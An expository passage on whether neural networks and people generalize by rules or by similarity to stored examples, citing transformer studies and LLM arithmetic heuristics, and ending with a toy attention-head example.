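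Some experiments cleanly separate learners that use rules from learners that compare new objects with stored examples. Suppose a red square is a "dax", while a blue square and a blue circle are both "weps". A learner that uses the simplest rule will call a red circle a "dax", because shape made no difference to the label of the blue objects. One that relies on stored examples will favour neither label, because the red circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with a wep. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) uses this kind of test.

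*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) tested whether transformers generalize by following a rule or by similarity to examples. They followed the rule completely when they had learned the examples in training, and relied completely on similarity when the examples were in the text they were reading. Further training on sequences that required rules overcame this reliance on similarity. The same network design therefore produced both kinds of generalization.

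One argument for treating the distinction as a matter of degree is that some networks fit neither description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how several large language models do arithmetic. They found neurons that each implement a simple heuristic, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Together, these heuristics explained most of the models' correct answers. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and class it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. The transformers that counted 1s also fit neither description, because they use a general step followed by a memorized list.

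Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. *How do we generalize?* (2021) describes one view that following a rule is a special case of judging by similarity, with attention on a single feature, and another that it is a separate mechanism. People also differ in how they generalize. In one experiment, after learning that food A causes an allergic reaction, some participants expected A and B together to cause one too, while others applied the rule behind the examples and predicted that the combination was safe.

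The first view can be applied to an attention head. Suppose a head in the "swap" network has to pick the second word. It scores each word by adding 4 if the word is in second place, plus a number that depends on the word itself. The head picks correctly unless the first word's number exceeds the second word's by 4 or more. If the numbers for the 20 words lie between −1 and 1, the gap is never that large, so the head works for every pair. If they range from −3 to 3, it fails when the first word's number is near 3 and the second's is near −3.

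The two heads differ only in degree, in how strongly they respond to the words. Whether a head gets all 400 commands right is yes or no, and the answer changes at a definite point. That answer holds only for those 20 words, because the number for a new word could lie outside their range.
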